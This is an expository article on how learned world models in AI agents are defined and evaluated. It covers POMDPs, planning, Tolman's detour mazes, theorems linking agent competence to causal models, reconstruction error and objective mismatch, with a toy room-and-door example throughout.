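# Transfer to a different environment as a test of learned world models

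## World models and the ways they are scored

A world model is what an agent has learned that lets it predict or evaluate the consequences of actions in an environment. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a web browser. The environment is the system the agent acts in, including its possible states and the rules for how they change. An agent with a good model can simulate a course of action before taking it. Researchers disagree about what evidence shows that a model is good. Many measure how closely its predictions match recorded data, or how much reward the agent earns in the environment where it trained. A more demanding test is to change the environment after the agent has learned about it and see whether the model still helps.

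### An agent in a small room

An example room has nine cells, in columns A, B and C and rows 1 to 3 counted from the bottom. A wall separates column C from column B, and its only door is between B2 and C2. A button in A3 toggles the door between open and closed. There is food in C2. The agent starts in A1 and has five actions. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, or press, which does nothing outside A3. A move into a wall or a closed door leaves the agent where it was. The agent perceives only the cell it occupies and whatever blocks that cell's four sides.

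The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the agent's cell and the door's position, which gives 18 possible states. An *observation* is what the agent perceives of the state. The agent can see the door only from B2 and C2. Elsewhere it perceives the same thing whether the door is open or closed, so there are only 11 possible observations. The *dynamics* are the rules that give the next state from the current state and action. In this room they fit in a table of 90 entries, one for each pair of state and action. If the floor were slippery, an entry would hold probabilities, such as 0.9 for moving up and 0.1 for staying put. The *reward* is a number that measures success at the task, such as 1 for entering C2 and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from what the agent has observed. A good policy for this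 room has to use past observations as well as the present one, because the agent cannot see from A3 whether the door needs opening.

The standard mathematical description of such a setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, write it as a tuple

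⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The transition function T assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over next states, and the observation function Ω assigns to each state and action a distribution over observations. Their version has no reward because their agents explore without one. For an agent with a task, a reward function R joins the tuple as a sixth member.

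Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds two symbols for agents that face more than one setting: *e* for the environment and *g* for the task. The dynamics become p(s′ | s, a, e), the probability of next state s′ given state s, action a and environment e, and the reward becomes r_g(s, a). Moving the food from C2 to C3 changes g, while moving the door from row 2 to row 3 changes e. Researchers call a change in the rules, such as moving the door, a dynamics shift. The agent knows its task but has to infer from experience which environment it is in.

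### What a world model takes in and gives out

The most common kind of world model takes the history h of observations and actions so far, together with an action a that the agent is considering, and assigns a probability p(o′ | h, a) to each possible next observation o′. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the observations that actually followed in recorded experience, usually by maximizing the sum of log p(o′ | h, a) over all recorded steps. To predict further ahead, the agent feeds a predicted observation back into the model with another action, and repeats.

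The prediction has to account for uncertainty about both the state and the environment. According to Zhu, the correct probability is an average over every state and every environment that the history leaves possible, each weighted by how likely the history makes it. An agent that once saw the door closed from B2, and has since pressed the button, should expect to find it open. An agent in an unfamiliar room may not know what the button does. Its past transitions are evidence about the rules, so history is useful in an unknown environment even to an agent that can see the whole state.

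Models differ in what they predict. Some predict observations directly, such as the next camera frame. Some of these use only earlier frames and not the action, so they can be trained on ordinary video. But their predictions average over whatever the people or robots in the footage tended to do. After training on enough recordings of a competent agent walking through an open door, such a model would predict that an agent in B2 will next appear in C2, even if that agent is considering a step to the left.

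A camera frame can contain a million pixel values, few of which matter for any decision. Latent-space models therefore compress the history into a short list of numbers z and predict the next z from the current z and the action. The model learns z, which need not correspond one to one with the states of the environment. Training the compression and the prediction together can fail in a known way, which Zhu illustrates with an encoder that maps every history to the same constant, so that its predictions are perfect but contain no information. PlaNet and Dreamer, two well-known latent models, learn to reconstruct the observation from z, so z must retain information about it. Models in the JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architectures) don't reconstruct the observation, so they need another safeguard, such as a training penalty that keeps the values of z spread out. Zhu calls a compressed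 representation *control sufficient* if an agent that uses it can do as well as an agent with the full history.

A model can go further and predict only reward and value. Value is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards, usually with distant rewards counting for less. For the room, such a model would have to track the agent's cell and the door, but could ignore the colour of the walls. It may never produce a recognisable picture of the room.

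Other models are programs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models for language-model agents, orders them from flexible to formal: free-form text, structured records with an explicit schema, and executable code. In code, the button's rule is one line that flips the door if the action is "press" and the agent is in A3. Code applies the same rules every time it runs, whereas a prose description can contradict itself from one step to the next. However, code suits only environments with precise rules.

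Finally, a world model can be implicit in a system that nobody built as one. A policy trained to imitate good behaviour may have to capture some of the environment's dynamics to act well. A clearer case is a language model trained to predict the next piece of text in transcripts that alternate between observations and actions. The network works as a policy when it predicts actions, but it also has to predict observations, which are the environment's responses. Zhu cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, as evidence that internal representations of a world can emerge this way. He adds that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

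### How an agent plans with a model

Suppose the agent is in A1 and saw on an earlier visit to B2 that the door was closed. It then plans in a loop.

1. The agent proposes sequences of actions up to a fixed length, the horizon. With five actions and a horizon of six there are 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences. Larger problems have far too many to list, so the planner samples some or searches selectively.
2. It runs each sequence through the model and records the predicted outcomes.
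3. It scores each sequence, either by adding up the predicted rewards or by measuring how close the final predicted state comes to a goal. In the room only two sequences reach the food within six steps: up, up, press, down, right, right; and the variant that goes right before going down.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and discards the rest.
5. It takes in the new observation and plans again from there.

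Engineers call this procedure model predictive control. Replanning at every step limits the damage from wrong predictions. An agent that had assumed the door was open would go up and to the right, reach the closed door at B2, and need six more actions to go back, press the button and return. It would take eight actions in total, when six would have been enough.

Replanning does not help in the same way when the model's dynamics are wrong. If the button is now in A1 but the model still places it in A3, the agent presses in A3, walks to B2, finds the door closed and plans another trip to A3. It repeats this until something revises the model. Revising a learned model with data from the new environment is called *adaptation*, and using it there without further training is called *zero-shot transfer*.

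An agent can also use a model to generate simulated experience and train a policy on it by reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error). The agent then acts from the policy without searching. This makes decisions faster, but any errors in the model affect the policy. Reinforcement learning that uses a predictive model in either way is *model-based*. *Model-free* methods learn values or a policy directly from experience, without predicting the next state.

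### Tolman's mazes and the return of a term

The idea of testing a model by changing the task is older than AI. The American psychologist Edward Tolman used rats in mazes to argue against the behaviourist view that animals learn only associations between stimuli and responses. In a latent-learning experiment, the animal first explores a maze that offers no reward. The experimenter then adds food and observes whether the animal uses what it learned during the unrewarded exploration. In a detour experiment, the animal learns a route to food, then the experimenter blocks that route and observes whether the animal picks the best remaining one.

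Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, recast the latent learning and detour experiments as grid worlds and showed that they test different things, since latent learning changes only the reward while a detour changes the dynamics. A model-free learner stores only long-run values, so it fails both tests until it has travelled from the starting point through the changed part of the maze. A model-based learner passes both as soon as it knows about the local change. An intermediate kind of learner uses the *successor representation*, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each future state. It can cope with newly placed food by combining the stored visits with the new reward, but in its original form it fails the detour because the stored visits still run through the barrier.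 Success after a change of reward is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will handle a change of dynamics.

The best-known detour maze, by Tolman and Honzik, had three paths to the food, with Path 1 the shortest and Path 3 the longest. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) reproduced the protocol in simulation. For thirteen days, a barrier closed Path 1 alone on most runs, and the right response was to turn back and take Path 2. On the final day, the barrier stood on a stretch that Paths 1 and 2 share. An animal that had only learned to take Path 2 when Path 1 was blocked would run into the same barrier again, while an animal that knew how the paths connect would go straight to Path 3. Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats favoured Path 3. The 40 simulated rats, which planned over a learned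 map of connected places, favoured it too. The simulation shows that planning over such a map is enough to produce the behaviour, but it cannot show that real rats plan this way.

Another of Tolman's experiments has mostly failed to replicate. In the "sunburst" maze of 1946, rats learned a winding route to food, then found it blocked and were offered 18 new paths that fanned out in different directions. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that led closest to the old food location. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments with this design, including the original, and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. Tolman's rats also explored the new layout for an average of three and a half minutes before committing to a path, so their choices drew on experience of the changed maze as well as on training. This makes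 the result harder to interpret as zero-shot transfer. The failed replications weaken the case that rats in this maze used a map, but they do not count against the method of changing the maze after learning.

*Business World Model* (2026) traces the idea of world models in AI through the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who described thought as running small-scale models of reality, the symbolic models of early AI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 work on neural networks that learned an environment's dynamics. The term "world model" became popular again with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which presented its system as a distillation of papers from 1990 to 2015. The system had three parts: one compressed each video frame into a short code, another predicted the next code from the current code and the action, and a small controller chose the actions. In one experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber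 trained the controller entirely inside the model's simulation and then moved it to the actual game.

The term "world model" still has no universally accepted definition, according to *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper. The survey adds that the label now covers video generators that do not model actions or rewards. *WorldFoundry* (2026) treats the lack of a shared definition as an obstacle to research. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would reserve the term for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how it changes, and generate testable predictions. Zhu prefers a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, provided it supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

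### Four ways to score a model

With so many kinds of system under one name, researchers have used several sorts of score:

- Reconstruction error measures the difference between an observation and the model's reproduction or prediction of it, often averaged over pixels.
- Code length counts the bits needed to store recorded data using the model's predicted probabilities, so that an event to which the model gave probability 1/8 costs three bits.
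- Reward in the training environment measures how well the agent performs its task in the place where it learned.
- Behaviour in a changed environment records what the agent does once the rules, the observations or the task differ from those it learned under.

Some scores apply only to certain kinds of model. Reconstruction error requires a model that outputs observations, which excludes models that predict only reward and value. Code length requires a model that outputs explicit probabilities. The two scores based on action require no access to the model, so an experimenter can apply them to a neural network, a handwritten program, a person or a rat. Warrier and colleagues based their evaluation protocol, WorldTest, on behaviour in a changed environment partly because this does not restrict how an agent represents its knowledge.

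## Why success in the training environment does not settle the question

An agent that earns full reward in its training environment has shown that its behaviour works there, but it may still lack a good world model. Its experience may fit several models that disagree about what it has not tried, or it may have earned the reward without using a model at all.

### Two rules that fit the same experience

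Suppose the agent in the room with the door can see the door from every cell, and every training run goes the same way. The door starts closed, the agent presses the button at step 9, and the door is open at step 10. After a thousand runs, the agent could have learned either that the button opens the door or that the door opens at step 10 whatever the agent does. Both rules predict every run perfectly, so their reconstruction error is zero. Their code length is also zero, because each gives probability 1 to what happened. An agent that keeps to its routine earns the same reward with either rule.

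More runs of the same kind do not help distinguish the two rules. In Bayesian terms, each run multiplies the odds between them by the outcome's probability under one rule divided by its probability under the other. That ratio is 1 every time, so if the odds were even at the start, they are still even after a thousand runs. Only a run in which the agent does not press at step 9 can change the odds.

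| What the agent does | If the button opens the door | If the door opens at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Presses at step 9 | Opens at step 10 | Opens at step 10 |
| Never presses | Stays closed | Opens at step 10 |
| Presses at step 5 | Opens at step 6 | Opens at step 10 |

A run without a press eliminates one of these rules, but not all the others. For example, the button might work only at step 9. That rule matches "the button opens the door" on the first two rows of the table and differs only on the third.

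An enormous number of rival models usually fit the agent's experience in training. The room's rules fill a table of 90 entries, and the shortest route to the food uses only six of them. Each of the other 84 entries could be any of the 18 states, so 18⁸⁴ different tables, more than 10¹⁰⁵, agree with everything that happens on that route. The agent's expectations in untried cases depend on its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to extrapolate from limited data. A network that receives the step number as an input may learn a rule based on the step number more readily than one based on the button.

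A change in the agent's behaviour is enough to distinguish the two rules, even in the same room. The door example therefore shows a need for varied experience, and changing the environment is one way to get it. An agent that planned with the clock rule might correct itself during training, because it would skip the press, find the door closed at step 10 and learn that the rule was wrong. The problem is worse for agents that learn from fixed recordings or have settled into a routine.

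### Full reward without a model

In the original room, an agent that memorises only the six moves from A1 to the food earns the full reward on every run. Its list of moves does not show what the button does or where the wall is, so nobody could use it to predict the result of a different action.

An agent can succeed in its training environment without a model of it. If the agent starts at the left end of a corridor and the food is at the right end, "always move right" is the best policy, but it is hardly a model of the corridor. In an influential 1970 theorem, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows something much weaker, namely that under strong assumptions the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. That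 response could be the same for every state, as in the corridor.

To connect competence with a world model, a theorem has to require competence beyond a single task in a single setting. Researchers have proved one result that requires competence across many changes to the environment, and another that requires it across many goals in a single environment.

### Success under many changes to the environment

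*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The agent observes some or none of the variables and makes one decision, which is scored by a utility function.

For example, suppose the agent has to bet on whether the door is open. It sees neither the button nor the door, and it earns 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. The button is now unreliable, so the door is open with probability 0.7 when someone has pressed it and closed with probability 0.8 when nobody has.

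Richens and Everitt model a shift as an intervention on the process that generates the data. An intervention changes how one or more variables get their values and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Their theorem uses *local* interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f is a fixed function that ignores all other variables. A local intervention can hold the variable at one value, move an object a fixed distance, or turn "yes" into "no". The theorem's shifts also include hiding some of the agent's inputs and mixtures in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

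The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot train under it, so this is zero-shot transfer with an announced change. Unannounced changes are harder, so an agent needs at least as much knowledge to handle them, including everything it must know to handle announced ones.

Regret here is the expected utility that the agent loses compared with the best policy. The agent satisfies a regret bound δ if, for every shift σ in the set,

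E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

where π_σ is the agent's policy under that shift and π*_σ is the best one. Richens and Everitt prove that when δ is zero, the agent's policies determine every arrow and every probability among the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. When δ is small but positive, the policies determine an approximation. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

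The proof recovers these probabilities by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In the betting example it works as follows.

1. The experimenter announces a mixture. With probability q someone holds the button unpressed, and with probability 1 − q someone holds the door open.
2. At q = 1 the better bet is "closed", and at q = 0 it is "open". Somewhere in between, the two bets are equally good.
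3. The experimenter varies q and finds that the agent's bet switches at q = 0.625.
4. Let p be the unknown probability that the door is closed when the button is unpressed. "Closed" wins with probability qp, and "open" wins with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.625 only if p = 0.8.

The experimenter then repeats the procedure, this time mixing "button held down" with "door held closed". The bet switches at about q = 0.714, which gives a probability of 0.7 that a press leaves the door open. The door's probabilities change with the button's position, so the experimenter has learned from the agent's bets alone that the button is a cause of the door's position. If the door ran on a clock instead, its probabilities would be the same with the button up or down.

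Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered the underlying networks and measured how the errors depended on the regret bound. They also proved the converse of their theorem, that anyone with the correct network can work out the best policy under any of these shifts, and that an approximately correct network leads to small regret. So for this class of problems, knowing how to cope with all the shifts takes the same information as knowing the causal model.

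The result depends on several assumptions. The most restrictive for world models is that the agent's decision must not affect anything else that influences the utility. A bet or a medical diagnosis can satisfy this, but walking through a room and most control tasks do not. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this. The best decision must also depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one fixed decision would be best in every environment. The experimenter has to know the utility function and the list of variables. Finally, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have finely tuned parameters, for example when a variable affects the spread of the utility but never its average.

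The size of the set of shifts matters most for anyone designing a test. The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, and under mixtures of those interventions. One successful transfer proves much less. Suppose the experimenter only holds the button down, and the agent correctly bets "open". This shows only that the agent acts as if the door is more likely to be open than closed, and the same bet would be right whether the probability was 0.51 or 0.99. An agent that always bets "open" would also pass. Richens and Everitt expect that success under a smaller set of shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but less than the full network.

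Their theorem also makes the underdetermination problem more precise. Training data can show how often each combination of button and door occurs, but in general those frequencies fit a causal arrow in either direction. An agent that handles shifts in both variables has to know the direction, so it must get that knowledge from another source, such as interventions, data from the shifted settings or extra assumptions about how causes work.

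### Success at many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume a finite set of states, constant transition probabilities, and an agent that sees the whole state. The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other, which rules out traps. The agent's actions affect the environment, whereas the bets above did not, so the theorem covers navigation.

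A goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, next or eventually. Goals can be chained in sequence or offered as alternatives, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is *goal-conditioned*, meaning its policy chooses an action based on the goal and the history. Two parameters, n and δ, define its competence. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.5, an agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible policy.

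The theorem states that such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To see how the recovery works, suppose the agent can see the door from everywhere and the floor is slippery. A move up from A1 reaches A2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent at A1. The experimenter wants to infer that probability from the agent's choices.

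1. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Both require it to visit A1 and move up 50 times. One also requires the agent's very first action to be "up" and at most k of the 50 tries to succeed. The other requires its first action to be "press" and more than k of the tries to succeed.
2. The agent's first action reveals which alternative it is pursuing. An optimal agent pursues the likelier one.
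3. The experimenter raises k. At low values the agent starts with "press", because more than k successes are likely. It changes to "up" when k reaches 45, the median number of successes.
4. The estimate is (45 − ½)/50 = 0.89.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The experimenter only needs the agent to choose a first action, not to carry out the goals. A search that halves the range of k each time needs about six questions per probability here, while a step-by-step search could need 50.

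Each try uses two subgoals and the first action uses one, so 50 tries correspond to a depth of 101. For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √(0.18/50) = 0.06, so the estimate lies between 0.84 and 0.96. A depth of 401 would halve the error to 0.03. An agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it maintains its relative success rate on long goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, so the theorem does not require the agent to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand event from an impossible one.

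The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for a *myopic* agent, whose goals concern only the next state, places no bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely. For example, suppose every action has the same effect, moving the agent to A2 with probability x. Every choice is then optimal for every one-step goal, whatever x is, so the choices carry no information about x.

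An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure for recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model from behaviour when the agent has one, but it does not test whether agents trained without a model end up with one.

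The theorem challenges the idea that an agent must pass a transfer test to show that it has a model. Richens and colleagues never change the environment. Competence at enough long goals in one place already implies an accurate model of that place. Varied goals can also expose the mistake in the door example. If an experimenter asks the agent to have the door open by step 5, an agent that believes in the clock will not press the button. (The formal theorem excludes rules that depend on time, unless the state includes a clock.)

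Ordinary success in training falls well short of this condition. A memorised route satisfies one goal, and a benchmark with a few dozen short tasks is closer to the myopic case than to depth 101. In *General agents contain world models*, "contain" means only that the policy holds enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. The agent may not use that information to plan.

Later citations can omit these conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops language models that simulate the environments of language-model agents, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. The theorem applies to an agent that meets the competence condition in a finite, fully observed environment, and it does not imply that the agent's model will work in any other environment.

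Richens and colleagues themselves argue that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving varied goals in one environment. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp and opens a door in the same time step. The current through the lamp might drive the door, or the door's movement might switch on the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and an agent that knows them can plan for any goal in the room without knowing which case is true. If someone removes the bulb, the button no longer opens the door in the first case but still does in the second.

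### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and agents that cannot see the whole state. For a randomising agent, the experimenter looks at which first action is more probable. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could satisfy the competence condition by tossing a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

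Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can recognise them. After its first action, the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required tries, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely, and that depends on the transition probability.

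If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Both points limit the theorem's use in practice, since most real tasks carry some penalty for delay and an agent can check its progress only through what it observes.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. In the original proof, a goal may combine a huge number of alternative sequences, one for each order in which the successes and failures could fall, while the new proof needs only two sequences per goal. On the slippery floor, the agent could choose between failing once and succeeding several times in a row. An optimal agent would prefer 21 successes in a row to a single failure, because 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and the chance of failure is 0.1, but it would prefer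 a single failure to 22 successes in a row. These two choices place the probability of success between 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The new proof also needs far fewer goals, so its condition is closer to something an experimenter could test.

### A map of London in Paris

A correct map of London is useless in Paris, but it is still a good map because it lets its owner predict where each turn in London will lead. A world model should allow the same kind of prediction in its own environment. If a learned model is like a map, failure in a new environment may not count against it.

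The objection is correct about a test in which we move the agent from London to Paris and conclude from its failure there that it had no model of London. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not support such a test either, because it covers only shifts that keep the same set of variables, and Paris has different streets and therefore different variables.

Memorisation does not work after every change, however. If a bridge on the way to work closes, a Londoner with a map who hears about the closure can plan another route, while one who has only memorised the way cannot. Tolman's detour mazes used a change of this kind. The traveller does have to be told about the closure or see it. Otherwise even someone with an excellent map will go to the closed bridge, and that first mistake is not evidence about the quality of the map.

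The dispute is easier to settle once three claims are separated:

- **The agent has a model of this environment.** The map of London is an example.
- **The model captures reusable causes.** Parts of it stay correct when something else changes. A driver may know that closing a bridge sends its traffic to the neighbouring bridges, which is true in Paris as well.
- **The agent can learn new models.** A surveyor who arrives in Paris without a map can make one.

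Each claim can be true without the others. The surveyor may have the skill to map London while knowing nothing about it, and the map contains information about London without providing the skill to survey. In the room with the lamp, an agent can know every transition probability without knowing whether the lamp controls the door. Different tests therefore provide evidence about different claims, and a failure usually has more than one possible explanation.

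| Test | What success supports | How an agent could fail anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the training task | None of the three claims strongly | It has a good model but plans badly |
| Many long goals in the training environment | It has a model of this environment | It has a good model but plans badly |
| Many announced changes to that environment | Its model captures reusable causes | Its model is accurate only while nothing changes |
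| A new environment with time to explore | It can learn new models | It learns well from data but explores badly |
| A new environment with no time to explore | Its model captures causes that both environments share | The environments share too little |

How fast a model adapts can also be evidence that it has learned reusable causes. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) compared a causal model with another model of the same data, where one variable causes the other. The causal model adapted many times faster after an intervention on the cause.

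The unreliable button shows why this could happen. A causal model stores three numbers: how often someone presses the button, and how often the door is open with and without a press. A model built in the reverse direction stores how often the door is open, and how often someone has pressed the button when the door is open and when it is closed. Both describe the training data equally well. Suppose presses become more common, rising from 50% of runs to 90%. Only one number in the causal model needs revising. In the reverse model, all three are wrong. The door is open in 65% of runs instead of 45%, the share of open doors that follow a press rises from 78% to 97%, and the share of closed doors that follow a press rises from 27% to 77%. If the door's mechanism changed instead, two numbers in the causal model could need revising, and its advantage would be smaller.

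A learner could also adapt quickly because it is good at learning, whatever it knew before. An experimenter can check this by putting an untrained copy of the same learner into the new environment. If the trained copy adapts faster, the difference comes from what it learned in the old environment.

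## Why accurate reconstruction does not show that a model is useful

Since reward on the training task is weak evidence of a good model, researchers often check the model's predictions instead. For models that output images, the usual check is reconstruction error, which requires only recorded data, not a task or an agent. But it normally weights every pixel equally, even though most decisions depend on only a few.

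### A ball in a 64 by 64 image

The most common version averages the squared difference between the real image x and the model's image x̂:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where N is the number of values in the image. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the image encoder in *World Models* with a loss of this kind, plus a second term that limits how much information the code can hold. They shrank each frame to 64 by 64 pixels and stored three colour values between 0 and 1 for each pixel, so N = 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288.

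Suppose the frames come from a game in which a white 2 × 2 pixel ball moves across a black background. The ball occupies 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 values, about 0.1% of the image. A model that leaves out the ball and gets everything else right has an error of 12/12,288, or about 0.001. A model that draws the ball correctly but makes the background slightly grey, at 0.04 instead of 0, has an error of about 0.0016. The model without the ball has the lower error, although nobody could use it to hit the ball.

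Squared error is also a problem when the ball's path is uncertain. Suppose the ball is equally likely to appear next in any of four separate places. A model that draws it in one of them is wrong three times out of four, and each mistake adds 24 to the squared error, because one ball is missing and another should not be there. Its expected error is therefore 18. The error is 12 for a model that draws no ball and 9 for one that draws a quarter-bright ball in all four places. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards drawing four faint balls, which matches no possible state of the game. This is one reason to have a model output a probability distribution instead of a single image.

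A program can also score well without learning any dynamics. If the ball moves two pixels per frame, a program that repeats the last frame has an error of 24/12,288, or 0.002.

Ha and Schmidhuber saw a similar pattern in their own encoder. In a level of the shooting game Doom, it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which made no difference to the player. In a car-racing game, it failed to reproduce the tiles on the road, although the agent earned its reward by driving over them. They concluded that training without a task cannot determine which details will matter for the task. Visible flaws in a reconstruction are also weak evidence against a model, since the racing agent that used this encoder still averaged 906 points over 100 trials, just above the 900 that counted as solving the game.

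### How a policy exploits a model's errors

A model's average error does not show where its errors are, and a planner can end up choosing actions for which they are largest. The planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong.

Suppose the agent in the room with the door has a model that is correct in 89 of its 90 entries. The wrong entry predicts that, while the door is closed, a move right from B1 takes the agent through the wall to C1. From A1, the planner finds a three-move route to the food (right, right, up) and chooses it over the real route, which takes six moves. The agent walks to B1 and keeps pushing against the wall, because replanning does not correct the model. An agent that moves at random would use the wrong entry only once in 90 steps on average, so the error hardly affects a score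 based on random play.

The Doom experiment in *World Models* is the best-known real case. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained the model on them to predict the next frame and whether the agent would die. In early attempts to train the controller inside this model, it learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which was possible in the real game.

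Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons. The controller could reach situations unlike any in the training data, where the model's predictions were unreliable. It also received the model's internal state as an input, which they compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To fix this, they made the simulation more random by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the model samples from its predicted distribution. At 1.0 the model follows the learned probabilities, and at low settings it nearly always picks the most likely outcome. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game.

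| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers that looked nearly perfect inside the model were slightly worse than random. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters did not fire whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. The controller with the best real score was trained in a simulation that was harder and less predictable than the game itself. Scores varied a lot between games, with a standard deviation of about 550 at the best setting, so the exact optimal temperature is uncertain. But the researchers could not have found it from the scores inside the model, which only fall as the temperature rises, so they had to test in the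 real game.

### Accuracy and control as different objectives

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *objective mismatch* for the problem of optimising one quantity in the hope of improving another. Here, the model is trained to maximise the likelihood of the next observation, but the aim is for an agent using it to earn more reward. In the paper's experiments, models with higher likelihood did not always produce better control.

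The model with one wrong entry leaves the agent stuck at a wall, but a much less accurate model can guide it to the food. Suppose a model is right about the six moves on the real route and predicts that every other action changes nothing. It is wrong in 34 of its 90 entries, but its only route to the food is the real one, so the agent gets there in the minimum six moves.

Lambert and colleagues proposed giving some training examples more weight than others. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the many remedies that followed in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists the accumulation of errors as one cause of the mismatch. Models are usually trained to predict one step ahead, but planning requires predicting many steps. A model with a 99%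 chance of getting each step right has only about a 60% chance of getting 50 steps right in a row. The paper also argues that the mismatch is often tolerable in a single task, where the model only has to be accurate in situations the agent visits, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

### Keeping only what matters for value

One response is to stop asking the model for observations and train it to support the right decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise with the Bellman update, the standard calculation that works out the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. For a policy π, a function v that assigns a value to each state, and a model m, the update is

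(T_m^π v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

The policy π supplies the action in state s, and the model m supplies the reward r and the next state s′. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models m and m′ are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

(T_m^π v)(s) = (T_m′^π v)(s) for every state s, every π in Π and every v in V.

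A model can satisfy this condition and still predict things that never happen. Suppose a faulty lift takes its passenger to floor 1 or floor 3 with equal probability. In the current task, floor 1 has value 0, floor 2 has value 5 and floor 3 has value 10. A model that always predicts floor 2 gives the ride an expected value of 5, which is correct. If the task changes so that only floor 2 has any value, say 10, the model gives the ride a value of 10, but the true value is 0 because the lift never stops there.

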